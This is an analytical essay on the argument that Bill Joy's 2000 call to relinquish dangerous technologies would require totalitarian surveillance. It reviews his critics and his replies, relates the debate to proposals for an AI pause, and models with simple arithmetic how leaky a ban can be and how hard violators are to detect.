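# The objection that giving up dangerous technologies would require totalitarian surveillance

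## The proposal to give up dangerous technologies and what it admitted about privacy

Relinquishment means choosing not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because people judge it too dangerous. The best-known call for it in civilian science came from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in the American magazine *Wired* in April 2000 that humanity should give up the most dangerous lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. Libertarians and a number of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits) answered that no one could enforce such a ban without watching everybody. Some of these critics called the system of control it would require totalitarian. The term is stronger than "authoritarian" or "intrusive" because a totalitarian state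 seeks control over all of social life and leaves no protected private sphere or independent check on its power.

The dispute centres on verification, the means by which the parties to a ban check that the others are keeping it. The same dispute has returned with artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 campaigners and researchers have called for an AI pause, a temporary or indefinite halt or cap, set by agreement or law, on the development of more capable AI. Many would police it through compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Their opponents have revived the charge that Joy's critics made in 2000.

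Joy had conceded part of that charge before anyone made it. Near the end of his essay, he wrote that checking compliance with a ban would reduce privacy, and he proposed some safeguards. He mostly did not supply the details needed to judge how large a concession this was.

### Why Joy thought small groups were the danger

Joy was an unlikely person to propose this. According to Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000), he led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, left the university in 1982 to cofound the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and became its chief scientist in 1998. The press made much of his background. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, stressed that the warning came from an inventor of modern technology rather than one of its critics. By July, Wired's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), was reporting that responses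 had begun to arrive within hours and that the Times of London had repeated a comparison with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy based his case for danger on self-replication. He argued that a bomb goes off once, whereas an engineered microbe, a nanoscale machine or a robot might copy itself and spread. In the twentieth century, building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely, while chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could do what only states had done before. He called the result "knowledge-enabled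 mass destruction". In May 2000 he told an audience that someone might soon release a self-propagating bomb as easily as someone had just released the "I Love You" computer virus, The Harvard Crimson reported.

Joy saw that dangerous activities were coming to need fewer people and less material, equipment, energy and space, which made them less visible. He himself raised the problem this posed for enforcement as early as October 1999, in a talk that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences printed the next year. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) described the coming technologies as small, portable and usable by small groups, and said that this made them much harder to control "and, therefore, more dangerous".

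That inference creates a problem for anyone who wants a ban. Joy's main reason for giving the technologies up is that a small group with common equipment could do the dangerous work, but this would also make violators hard to catch. A critic can therefore accept his account of the danger and ask how anybody would find such a group. If the work turns out to need more people, machines or materials than Joy supposed, a ban becomes easier to police, but part of his reason for alarm goes away.

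Joy dismissed defensive shields as unworkable or dangerous in themselves, and called relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see. He meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is broader than banning a weapon or a machine, and harder to inspect for, because people pursue knowledge largely by reading, calculating and talking to colleagues, and inspectors would have no obvious place to look.

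### The passage on verification

Joy spent five paragraphs on verification. He called it a difficult problem, "but not an unsolvable one", because arms controllers had already done much of the relevant work for the biological weapons treaty and others. He thought the remaining task was to apply that work to technologies that are far more commercial than military.

Joy also said that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling the forbidden activity from the legitimate one. A fermenter, for example, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so an inspector who finds one has learned very little and must ask for samples, records and the names of the staff. The more alike the two activities are, the deeper the inspector has to look, and the more unrelated private information he sees. Joy wrote that verification would need "transparency", which causes this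 loss of privacy.

By this rule the problem of 1945 had been simpler, as Joy acknowledged. Nuclear technology divided reasonably well into civil and military uses. The nature of atomic tests and the ease of measuring radioactivity both helped with monitoring, since instruments can often detect these signals from a distance, without anyone entering a building or opening a file. Military research could also stay inside national laboratories such as Los Alamos. Joy mentioned the laboratories because they could keep results secret, but they were also easier to monitor because they were few and governments ran them.

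None of this carried over to the new technologies, which did not divide into civil and military uses. With so much money at stake, Joy could hardly imagine confining them to national laboratories. Enforcement would therefore need a regime like that for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". That model was weak, because in 2000 the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and so no working system of checks for Joy to enlarge.

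Joy admitted that the regime would "inevitably" set individual privacy and the wish to protect proprietary information against the need for verification. He expected strong resistance to "this loss of privacy and freedom of action", wording that treats the loss as a given rather than as something that might happen if governments handled a ban badly.

Even so, Joy did not concede his critics' later claim that giving up these technologies would require totalitarian surveillance. Most of his passage describes inspection, the checking of declared or suspected sites, such as laboratories and factories, under agreed rules. Even with tens of thousands of sites, this differs from mass surveillance, which is the routine observation of a whole population without individual suspicion. The exception is a single remark that verification would have to take place "in cyberspace as well as at physical facilities".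 That could mean auditing the databases of companies that deal in genetic sequences, or reading the files on every personal computer. Joy did not say which he meant, but the second reading is hard to rule out if the dangerous work requires only a personal computer.

### Safeguards that fit companies better than individuals

Joy's first safeguard was new legal protection for intellectual property. He wanted it so that companies would accept inspection, since they would resist opening their laboratories and computers if inspectors could take their trade secrets. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, an early reaction, found the verification regime impractical but liked this idea, which it misread as a way to control technology through intellectual property rights.

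He had named two interests at risk, the privacy of individuals and the secrets of firms, and this remedy serves the firms. The passage offers individuals no equivalent protection, such as a warrant requirement, a limit on what inspectors may keep, or a court or ombudsman to hear complaints.

Joy was also unsure how the commercial side would work. In an interview that April, Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he suggested patents that the authorities would not publish, so that a company could own its work on a dangerous virus without teaching everyone how to repeat it. He immediately began to doubt the idea because he could not see how anyone would enforce a secret patent. He said it "sounds like Kafka", since it reminded him of trials in which the accused do not know the charge.

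Joy's other safeguards relied on conscience. Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath, and they would blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy tied this to an appeal by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Relying on conscience is the most attractive part of the scheme for privacy, because colleagues already know what goes on in their laboratory and whistleblowing requires no new observers or records.

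But whistleblowing requires colleagues, and a person working alone with a computer has none. Someone intent on mass murder will not feel bound by an oath. Joy's safeguards suit universities and companies, where most of the work takes place, but his case for danger relies heavily on people outside them.

### Who would inspect, and whom

In a letter to Wired, the computer consultant Tom Cantlon asked the missing question, "Who gets to decide?" Salon's interviewer asked Joy much the same thing, and suggested an international body or the scientists themselves. Joy named no one. He replied with seven ways in which the new technologies differed from nuclear technology, all of them good reasons for worry and all making regulation harder. Progress was very fast. Self-replication let one person's act have a wide effect, and no one could recall what that person had released. The work was commercial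 and enormously valuable. A fast personal computer might be all that a designer needed. The products blurred the line between machines and living things, and nobody could foresee in detail what they would do.

Joy's answers about whom to watch differ. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies. It would be difficult, though not inconceivable, to manage many firms with disastrous capabilities in their laboratories. He could not accept every person in the world having the same power. Yet in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published in the magazine *Wild Duck Review* the same year, he said that film-style megalomaniacs concerned him less than a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous result, and that policing could not deal with such ventures as readily. The difference matters a good deal for privacy. Inspectors can monitor businesses by visiting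 them, but monitoring every private person would require some way into homes, or into the supplies and information that reach them.

Joy came closest to answering the question of powers when he told Salon that individuals cannot be free to use anything so powerful, and that something therefore has to be restricted: "their actions, the information itself, the tools to do it". He did not choose among the three and presented them almost as interchangeable, which they are not. A government can restrict tools by watching a few suppliers and their customers. Restricting information requires secrecy or censorship, which affects publishers, databases and readers. Restricting actions requires observing what people do, which is the closest of the three to the surveillance that the critics feared.

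Joy's verification passage does not mention penalties, although a story he told a few pages earlier shows their importance. After the war the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, helped to write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that states hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who credited the report with finding a way to prevent a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government". In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which grew out of the report, to the United Nations. The plan added sanctions, which in Rhodes's view doomed it, though Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. Governments therefore failed to agree on who would hold the power and what would happen to a violator even for nuclear weapons, which Joy considered the simpler case, with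 its rare materials and measurable radiation.

Joy told Walker that society lacked the institutions for such decisions and would have to develop new ones. Others took up the problem at his prompting. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences* describes meetings in 2000 and 2001 and a working group on biotechnology. The group examined the claim by Joy and others that existing legal, economic and social controls were dangerously inadequate.

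### The remedies Joy added later

Part of the vagueness was deliberate. Joy told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions. Shortly after the essay came out, he published a short list of suggestions in a Washington Post opinion piece, which he wished had received more attention. By 2003 he had also written a book manuscript of prescriptions, but he held it back because the prescriptions did not satisfy him.

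Joy (2000) proposed a separate list of measures, which he called simple, in *Gare aux robots cinglés* ("Beware of crazy robots"), published in the French newspaper *Libération* in August 2000. Scientists would draw up their own Hippocratic oath, and a public debate would assess the new technologies and their risks. Companies that wanted to use dangerous techniques would have to buy expensive insurance, which would push them towards safer methods. The most hazardous experiments, such as work on the smallpox genome, would take place in secure laboratories under international control, even when the research was commercial. He would ban a few technologies, including "unlimited" nanotechnology.

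This is more definite than anything in the *Wired* essay, and most of it would require little surveillance. Secure laboratories for smallpox, for example, involve known buildings and a known list of staff. But in the same article Joy predicted that within fifty years using these technologies would be as easy as printing a page on a laser printer, with no special equipment or rare materials. If he was right, the outright ban on unlimited nanotechnology would bring back the whole problem of verification, and the article contains no method for solving it.

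Joy later put more weight on insurance. JohnHeron, in *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research*, summarised a 2004 profile in which Joy wanted compulsory catastrophe insurance for businesses whose research their peers considered risky. He also wanted guilds of scientists with the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas, such as the genetic code of the plague. By 2006, in the interview *How much do we need to know?*, he presented insurance as an alternative to regulation. Actuaries would price catastrophe into the cost of doing business, and the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. Insurers need to examine only the firms that apply for cover, but the lone individual in the 2000 essay would presumably not apply and so would not be examined.

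## The charge of totalitarianism in 2000 and 2001

Joy had admitted that a ban would require giving up some privacy. His critics thought he had badly understated the loss, and several wrote of totalitarianism or a police state. They did not all mean the same thing, and some of their arguments contradict each other.

### An excuse for more control

The earliest warning came from Peter Trei of the encryption company RSA Security, who took Joy's fears seriously. On 15 March 2000 he wrote to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of people who wanted to use cryptography to keep governments out of private life. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei (2000) said that Joy was no crank and was talking about the possible end of the human species, but he worried about how other people would use the essay. He called it "manna from heaven" for anyone hoping to centralise and tighten control,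 and he had no doubt that people who wanted to restrict privacy and anonymity would cite it. Declan McCullagh (2000) forwarded the message the same day to Politech, a mailing list on politics and technology.

Trei was predicting how people in power would behave, not saying that a ban would need surveillance, and he could turn out to be right even if no government ever attempted a ban. In June a member of the extropians' list, a forum for transhumanists who wanted as few limits on technology as possible, made a similar prediction in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000). The writer expected every interest group that hoped to coerce other people to learn to speak of relinquishment, and could not wait to see what Greenpeace or the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian lobby, would want everyone to give up next. Few of Joy's readers seem to have agreed with the writer. *Wired* had printed replies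 from 85 of them, and the writer was disappointed that most were favourable.

There is little sign that the prediction came true in the form Trei gave it. Early in 2002 a reader of the news site of the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, complained about proposed British laws that would let the government veto private research and censor the results. Trei feared measures of this sort, but the reader mentioned neither Joy nor relinquishment. By 2003 Joy himself was worrying about a government that threatened civil liberties in the name of stopping terrorists, which was a far more persuasive reason for surveillance than his magazine essay.

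George Gilder and Richard Vigilante made a harsher accusation in the *American Spectator* in March 2001, that the plan itself was a bid for state power. Joy's wording only partly supports them. In his passage on verification, he named no enforcing body, did not use the word "surveillance", and doubted that national laboratories, the most obvious means of state control, could contain the work. But someone must have the power to enter a laboratory whose owner objects, and under a treaty that would almost certainly be a state or an agency that answers to states. Gilder and Vigilante therefore had good reason to expect the plan to give governments more power, but this does not show that Joy wanted that result.

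### Every garage, every basement

Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made the charge there in June 2000. In *Joy, to the World*, she called Joy's prescriptions "naive, blinkered, and totalitarian" and said that his own arguments contradicted them.

Much of her case concerns incentives. She argued that either the value of these technologies as weapons or the hope of health and wealth would be enough to defeat a ban. China and India, with a billion people each, would pour resources into nanotechnology to gain material plenty. There would always be rich eccentrics who wanted to live forever or cure someone they loved, and they could pay for cheap biotechnology. She also argued that if almost anyone could do the work, as Joy assumed, inspecting laboratories would not be enough. The regime would need "constant surveillance of every garage, every basement, every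 bathroom", and of every mountain hideaway, on a planet of six billion potential developers. Joy's analogy with the atomic bomb, by contrast, involved a few dozen world-class physicists.

Postrel did not believe anyone could run such a system. She pointed out that the authorities could not find one suspected bomber in the hills of North Carolina or destroy every cocaine facility in Central America. She thought Iraq showed that even twentieth-century weapons were not very hard to hide from inspectors when their owner controlled the territory. Her list of garages and bathrooms therefore mainly shows how hopeless she thought the ban would be, and is much weaker as a forecast of what governments would build.

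Postrel's charge of totalitarianism rests on more than surveillance. Joy had written that the future would be much less dangerous if people could agree, as a species, on what they wanted and where they were headed. Postrel asked how six billion people with their own plans could agree on anything, and accused him of imagining a world that follows a master plan. Such a plan is closer to the strict meaning of totalitarianism than bathroom searches are, because a state that decides for everyone which purposes are worth pursuing leaves very little of social life alone. But Joy was expressing a wish, and in the same passage he regretted that humanity had not gained the collective wisdom to make it practical. A ban on particular technologies, like a law against murder, does not require people to share a purpose.

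Postrel's objection in effect relied on Joy's own claim that the work would need so little that people could do it in their garages. If he was wrong about that, a government could prevent the work without monitoring people's bathrooms. Postrel didn't need to settle the point, because Joy had already conceded it.

The same month, a member of the extropians' list posted excerpts from another attack under the heading *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000). The article argued that bans on research had no chance of success and would require a global police state "even to fail plausibly". It cited the poor record of controls on nuclear research in Iraq and North Korea, and a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Because of that law, it argued, German missiles bombarded London "rather than the other way around".

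The British example weakens the argument more than it supports it. By the author's own account, the law worked, and Victorian Britain did not become a police state to enforce it. The ban on private experiments also did not stop the British government from building its own missiles. At most, the example suggests a different danger, that a country that gives up a technology alone may later face an enemy that has it.

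### The argument Max More put off

Max More, a philosopher and president of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist think tank, attacked relinquishment as unworkable and "ethically appalling" in the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). He added a third objection in brackets, that a ban would lead to authoritarian rule and would fail anyway, but said he would leave this for a separate response.

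He argued mainly that a ban would fail. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that promised enormous benefits. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and hateful or ambitious ones would not.

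Joy's reasoning reminded More of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More thought relinquishment seemed like a similarly safe bet only if one ignored how unlikely it was to work and how many sick people would go without treatment.

Max More's remarks on coercion were scattered. He wrote that Joy should have been explicit about the means that past opponents of free inquiry had used, such as burning books and state control of science, and that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". But he gave no reason to expect that a government whose ban was failing would keep adding powers until it became a tyranny, when it might instead give up or settle for a ban that some people evade.

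The separate response seems never to have appeared. In the institute's press release of 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), More repeated that relinquishment would shift power into dangerous hands, but he did not mention authoritarian control. He may have made the argument about authoritarian control privately, since he had told the extropians in March that he and Joy were both on a private *Wired* email list and that he meant to join the discussion there. Five years later, More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) defended the freedom to innovate in general terms.

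The closest thing to the promised argument came a year later, when More (2006) quoted Joy's passage on verification and called it "a terrifying claim" about the kinds of enforcement a ban would need. He then conceded that the passage leaves a lot to the imagination and only sounds drastic. This is a fair comment on Joy's vagueness, but it doesn't show that the plan leads to authoritarian rule. More also worried that global regulation might impose the most restrictive policies on everyone.

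### What Kurzweil called totalitarian

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book on intelligent machines had helped to alarm Joy, made the charge of totalitarianism against a different proposal. On 19 November 2001 he shared a panel at Washington National Cathedral with Joy and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted people to consider that the world had enough wealth and technological capability and "should not pursue more". Kurzweil (2001), in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species*, replied that this would require "a Brave New World type of totalitarian government" that uses technology to ban further technological development. He was referring to Aldous Huxley's novel, in which a world state keeps its subjects docile through breeding, conditioning and drugs.

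The novelist Vernor Vinge had noticed the same oddity a year earlier. In a letter to *Wired*, which the extropian quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he wrote that kinds of relinquishment that need "nonrelinquished enforcement" are probably bad. The people policing such a ban would keep powers that everyone else had given up.

The news item about the panel on Kurzweil's website, *Kurzweil proposes national defense program for genetic, nanotechnology and robotics technologies*, attributed different positions to Joy and McKibben. It credited Joy with a call to relinquish broad areas such as nanotechnology, and McKibben with the idea of a complete ban. The Foresight Institute's summary does not make this distinction, and presents the remark as a reply to anyone who wanted to halt genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil had described his disagreement with Joy as narrow. In *Promise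 and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they agreed that technology should progress but differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how specifically to define what should be given up.

Yet the summary was partly fair. At a meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, Kurzweil said that to prevent the apocalypse Joy feared, "you'd basically have to stop all technological development", according to a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette article excerpted by the Foresight Institute. Stopping all development would probably take militaristic state control.

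He thought Joy's plan would lead to McKibben's because technologies are interconnected. On his account, nanotechnology is the end point of the general trend towards smaller parts, and many projects with different aims contribute to it, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to interfere with miniaturisation everywhere. In *Promise and Peril* he even quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had waged a bombing campaign against industrial society. Kaczynski had written that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones.

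Kurzweil did not consistently treat the good and bad parts of technology as inseparable. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which replicating machines would have to get their instructions from a secure central server. If engineers can leave out one dangerous feature and keep the rest of nanotechnology, then the good and bad parts can be separated in some cases, and giving up the bad ones need not mean stopping everything. This does not remove the difficulty More had raised, that careless or hostile developers will refuse even a narrow restriction. Kurzweil's answer included computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

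Kurzweil's main argument against Joy was that abandoning broad areas of technology would push the work underground, where ethics and regulation could not reach it and terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. This argument assumes a government that is not totalitarian, since it can outlaw research but cannot detect research that continues in secret. Yet on the same evening in 2001, Kurzweil used both this argument and the charge of totalitarianism. He never quite put it this way, but the two are most coherent as a dilemma in which an ordinary government would drive the research underground and a totalitarian one could stop it only by taking away everyone's freedom.

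### Four claims that do not all fit together

The critics made four different claims between them, and Postrel and More each made more than one.

| Claim | What happens under a ban | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to enforce | The dangerous work goes on, in secret or abroad | Reason; Extropy Institute; Kurzweil, of bans on broad areas; The Register, with no charge of tyranny |
| Enforceable only by tyranny | The work stops, in a state that controls everyone | Kurzweil, of a halt to all technology |
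| Tyrannical and still ineffective | People lose their freedom and the work goes on anyway | *Article critiquing Bill Joy*; Extropy Institute, in the reason More put off; Reason, on one reading |
| A pretext for power | Officials gain power whether or not the work stops | Trei; Gilder and Vigilante |

The clearest conflict is between the claim that a ban is impossible and the claim that only a tyranny could enforce one. If no amount of surveillance would catch a determined group, a tyranny would not catch it either. Both claims can still be true if "enforcement requires tyranny" is vacuously true, meaning true only because enforcement can never happen, but then the charge is no reason for alarm. Critics who want to hold both have to mean that a ban is impossible for a free society, which is a reasonable position but restates the claim about tyranny.

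Critics disagree about whether total surveillance would work. Some say that only tyranny could enforce a ban, while others say that even tyranny would fail. Someone who shares Joy's fear of extinction may accept a police state that prevents it as the lesser evil, but nobody has a reason to accept one that doesn't. Critics who grant that tyranny would succeed therefore have to argue about what freedom is worth. Those who say it would fail need evidence of how often surveillance misses small groups, and in 2000 they had little beyond anecdotes about fugitives, drug laboratories and Iraq.

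The claims that a ban would be impossible and that it would be tyrannical are easier to reconcile if governments would try it anyway. A contributor to the extropians' list argued this in 2001, in a thread called *Re: Bill Joy again*, writing that Joy's remedies were unworkable "but very persuasive", and that their being unworkable would not stop people from trying them. Postrel's cocaine example lends this some support, since governments have fought the drug trade for decades without winning. The example also suggests a limit to the argument, because many of those governments became more intrusive and punitive, but most of the democracies among them did not become totalitarian.

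The charge of pretext is consistent with a ban that fails, because a ban that never works gives officials a lasting reason to ask for more powers. The charge is harder to reconcile with the claim that a ban truly needs surveillance of everyone. An official who asks for such surveillance to prevent a real catastrophe may be making a terrible mistake, but he is not using a pretext. Trei avoided this problem by accusing only the people who would exploit the danger, which he thought might well be real.

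### Joy's reply

At a forum in San Francisco in February 2001, Joy proposed limits on free speech to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. Richard Scheinin of the San Jose Mercury News, whose report Billings (2001) copied to the extropians' list, wrote that the proposal had led critics to describe Joy as an enemy of the open society. Joy responded by asking what people were getting from society "if we can't protect it from these kooks". Nobody at the forum took up the subject. That April, after hearing a radio broadcast of one of Joy's talks, Marlow (2001) wrote to the same list that he had previously thought Joy must have gone over the edge, but now found the argument for curtailing First Amendment rights "frighteningly valid".

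Joy answered the charge more fully in December 2003. Reiss noted that Joy had said parts of the war on terrorism infringed civil liberties, and asked whether he wasn't calling for something similar with technology. Joy replied that he was not saying the government should do it. He said centralised strategies did not work, citing Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme under Admiral John Poindexter to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. Scientists, he said, had to police themselves. He still wanted them to take an oath, and wanted international organisations to promote ethical conduct. His model was Pugwash, a series of conferences at which scientists had discussed arms control since 1957.

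Joy's stated objection to such programmes was that they fail, which More had also said about relinquishment. Joy gave no principle that would rule out a centralised system that worked. He also told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written in 2000, including his call for an enforced verification regime on an unprecedented scale. It is difficult to see who other than governments could run one. Either he had quietly dropped that proposal or he now expected scientists to do the work he had earlier assigned to inspectors.

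He also compared giving up technology to the limits each person in a democracy accepts on his own freedom so that everyone can have rights. People might have to do without some powerful technology, he said, "if we want to keep our civil liberties". Earlier in the interview, he had worried about a police state arising because the government is "protecting us" from terrorists. If weapons of mass destruction become widely available, attacks will follow, and governments will respond with surveillance. A society that gives up the technology early may therefore keep more of its freedom.

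This is a serious reply to Postrel and Kurzweil. They had compared the liberties people would have under a ban with those of their own day, while Joy compared them with whatever liberties would survive a man-made plague. But his argument works only if people really give the technology up. If the public suspects that a few have kept it, people will still be afraid and still demand surveillance.

Self-policing would have to be extraordinarily effective to remove that suspicion. The danger Joy described in 2000 could come from a single person, and a weapon that copies itself may need to be released only once. If a million people were able to make such a weapon and professional ethics restrained 999 out of every thousand, a thousand people would still be unrestrained.

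The case for self-policing is stronger than this arithmetic suggests, because the lone attacker relies on knowledge that other people have discovered and published. If researchers decline to make a discovery, or don't publish it, the attacker has less to work with and nobody has to put him under surveillance. Joy complained to Reiss about scientists who wanted to publish the genetic sequences of pathogens on the internet, and a professional code might well stop that.

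Two cases he raised in San Francisco suggest how much a code could do. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice accidentally created a disease that killed the animals, and then announced it. A stricter code might have made them hesitate to announce it, but could hardly have prevented the accident. In 1990, Russian scientists combined anthrax with a soil bacterium to make a form that resisted vaccines. An oath would be weak protection against such work if a scientist's own government wanted it done.

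Restraint also has to come before the discovery because, as Joy had said of dangerous ideas, "once they are out, they are out". Yet when Reiss asked what would get scientists to accept orders about their work, Joy answered, "Catastrophe." He was expecting self-policing to take hold only after the kind of event it was meant to prevent. He added that after one consequential accident, people would want to jail the researchers who publish such sequences.

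In 2006, More similarly recommended industry standards, self-regulation and transparency as alternatives to government restriction. He had just pointed out that no one would submit a nano-terrorist device to a regulator for approval, an objection that applies equally to a professional association.

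## The argument premise by premise

None of the critics of 2000 and 2001 set out the objection in steps. Postrel came closest, but she was writing a polemic and moved quickly. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. A ban on a dangerous technology is worth having only if almost nobody breaks it.
2. Breaking it takes only a small footprint, meaning few people and little material, equipment, energy or space, so violations are hard to see.
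3. A government can find such small violations only by watching everyone.
4. Watching everyone is totalitarian, or leads to totalitarian rule.
5. Totalitarian rule is worse than the danger, or another strategy gives similar safety at less cost to liberty.

If these premises are true, people should not attempt the ban. Joy could not easily reject the argument, because he had already conceded that dangerous work can be done on a small scale, and his fear that a single release might be enough to cause catastrophe comes close to conceding that a ban some people evade is worthless. His critics' weakest step was from universal surveillance to totalitarianism, which most of them treated as obvious.

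Someone who argues that people should reject a ban because only a tyranny could enforce it needs all five premises. Someone who argues that a ban is impossible has to show only that leaks are fatal, that violations are small and that even universal surveillance would miss too many of them. He needs no view about totalitarianism or the value of liberty. The claim that a ban would be tyrannical and still fail also relies on the prediction that governments would keep watching people long after surveillance had failed to stop the work.

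Trei's fear of a pretext does not depend on any of the five premises, because officials could misuse a new power even if violations were large and easy to find.

### When one violator is enough

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a simple model of a world in which many people can destroy civilisation. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of life elsewhere, but the model also suits Joy's problem. Let E be the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently and the first use is final, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

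(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos put E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he counted the authors of scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years and found more than 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five. Far fewer people were engineering organisms, but he thought a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. With a yearly chance of one in ten million for each of them, the risk of collapse would reach 1% in about ten years. Sotos wrote that nobody knows whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce P to zero.

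Sotos assumed that one use is enough, so his model can't show that this is true of any real technology. But it can show whether an imperfect ban would be worthless if it were true. Suppose a million people have the technology, and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year. Median survival is about seven years. If 99% of them obey a ban, 10,000 violators remain. Most people would call that a failure, but median survival rises to about 700 years.

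The critics have a good answer to this in More's point that responsible people would obey a ban and hateful ones would not. Suppose that 1,000 of the million people each have a yearly chance of one in 10,000, while everyone else's chance is one in a billion. Those 1,000 people then account for 99% of the risk, so a ban that they all ignore and everyone else obeys reduces the risk by only about 1%.

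But careful people have accidents, and if laboratory accidents raise their yearly chance to one in ten million, careful people account for half the risk and the same ban halves it. The value of a leaky ban therefore depends heavily on whether malice or accident is the greater danger. Joy had told Walker that an ordinary business venture with an unforeseen result worried him more than a megalomaniac did. If he was right, a ban that only businesses obeyed would still be well worth having.

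One violator is enough for disaster only if the product spreads by itself and does irreversible harm before anyone can stop it. An engineered plague with no vaccine might qualify. In a passage Joy quoted, Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. These might qualify too, although nobody has built anything like them.

Nuclear weapons are different because giving them up could make humanity much safer even without perfect compliance. Joy argued that getting rid of all but 100 of them would eliminate the threat of extinction. A state that secretly kept a dozen would seriously violate such an agreement, but humanity would still be much safer than before. Joy's favourite example of relinquishment, the American decision to give up biological weapons, did not depend on perfect compliance either. He argued that the weapons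 would have taken an enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer not creating them.

Delay also has some value if people can use the time. A ban that holds off an engineered disease for ten years may allow researchers to develop a vaccine. Sotos was less hopeful, because with a million possible attacks and a year needed for each defence, the danger could last a million years. An AI pause meant to give safety researchers more time partly succeeds if it only slows violators down, but it fails if a single violator can still build a system that does irreversible harm before the researchers are ready.

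The premise that a ban works only if almost nobody breaks it is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is nearly right for a plague that one malicious person can make and nobody can treat, which is the kind of case Joy stressed most.

### The arithmetic of catching everyone

Suppose that one success is enough, and that the authorities catch each violator in time with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of violators.

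| Number of violators | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

For a 90% chance that none of 1,000 violators succeeds, the authorities would have to miss no more than about one in 9,500. If ten new people break the ban every year, the chance that none of them succeeds falls from 90% in the first year to 13% over twenty years. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but a smaller one for a ban that ends when a defence is ready.

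The calculation assumes that each violator's chance of being caught is independent of whether the others are caught. In practice, one arrest may lead to several more, especially if violators work together or buy from the same supplier. In the extreme case, the system catches either everyone or nobody. If it catches everyone 99% of the time, the chance that nobody succeeds is 99% whether there are ten violators or 1,000. But violators can also teach each other how to avoid detection, which lowers the chance of catching them below 99%.

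Working together also makes people easier to detect. If each person independently has a 20% chance of giving himself away, the authorities will learn of someone working alone 20% of the time and of a group of ten 89% of the time. The objection is therefore strongest when one person can do everything alone.

The calculation also treats the number of violators as fixed, which leaves out deterrence. Many people would not start a project that carried a 99% chance of prison. If the threat deters 990 of 1,000 would-be violators, ten remain, and the chance that none succeeds is 90% again. Companies are probably easy to deter because they have a lot to lose, but someone who expects to die in his own plague is not. The ten who remain are also likely to be the most determined and the best at hiding. If the authorities have only a 90% chance of catching each of them, the chance that none succeeds drops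 to 35%.

Finally, not everyone who escapes detection will succeed, because building a dangerous organism may be difficult even when nobody is trying to stop them. If only one in 100 of those who escape can do it, then even with 1,000 violators there is a 90% chance that none succeeds.

### Innocent people among the suspects

A system that catches nearly every violator must also avoid accusing innocent people. If 1,000 of the six billion people in Postrel's article were violators, a system that flagged only 0.1% of innocent people would flag about six million of them. Even if it also flagged 990 of the violators, only about one suspect in 6,000 would be guilty.

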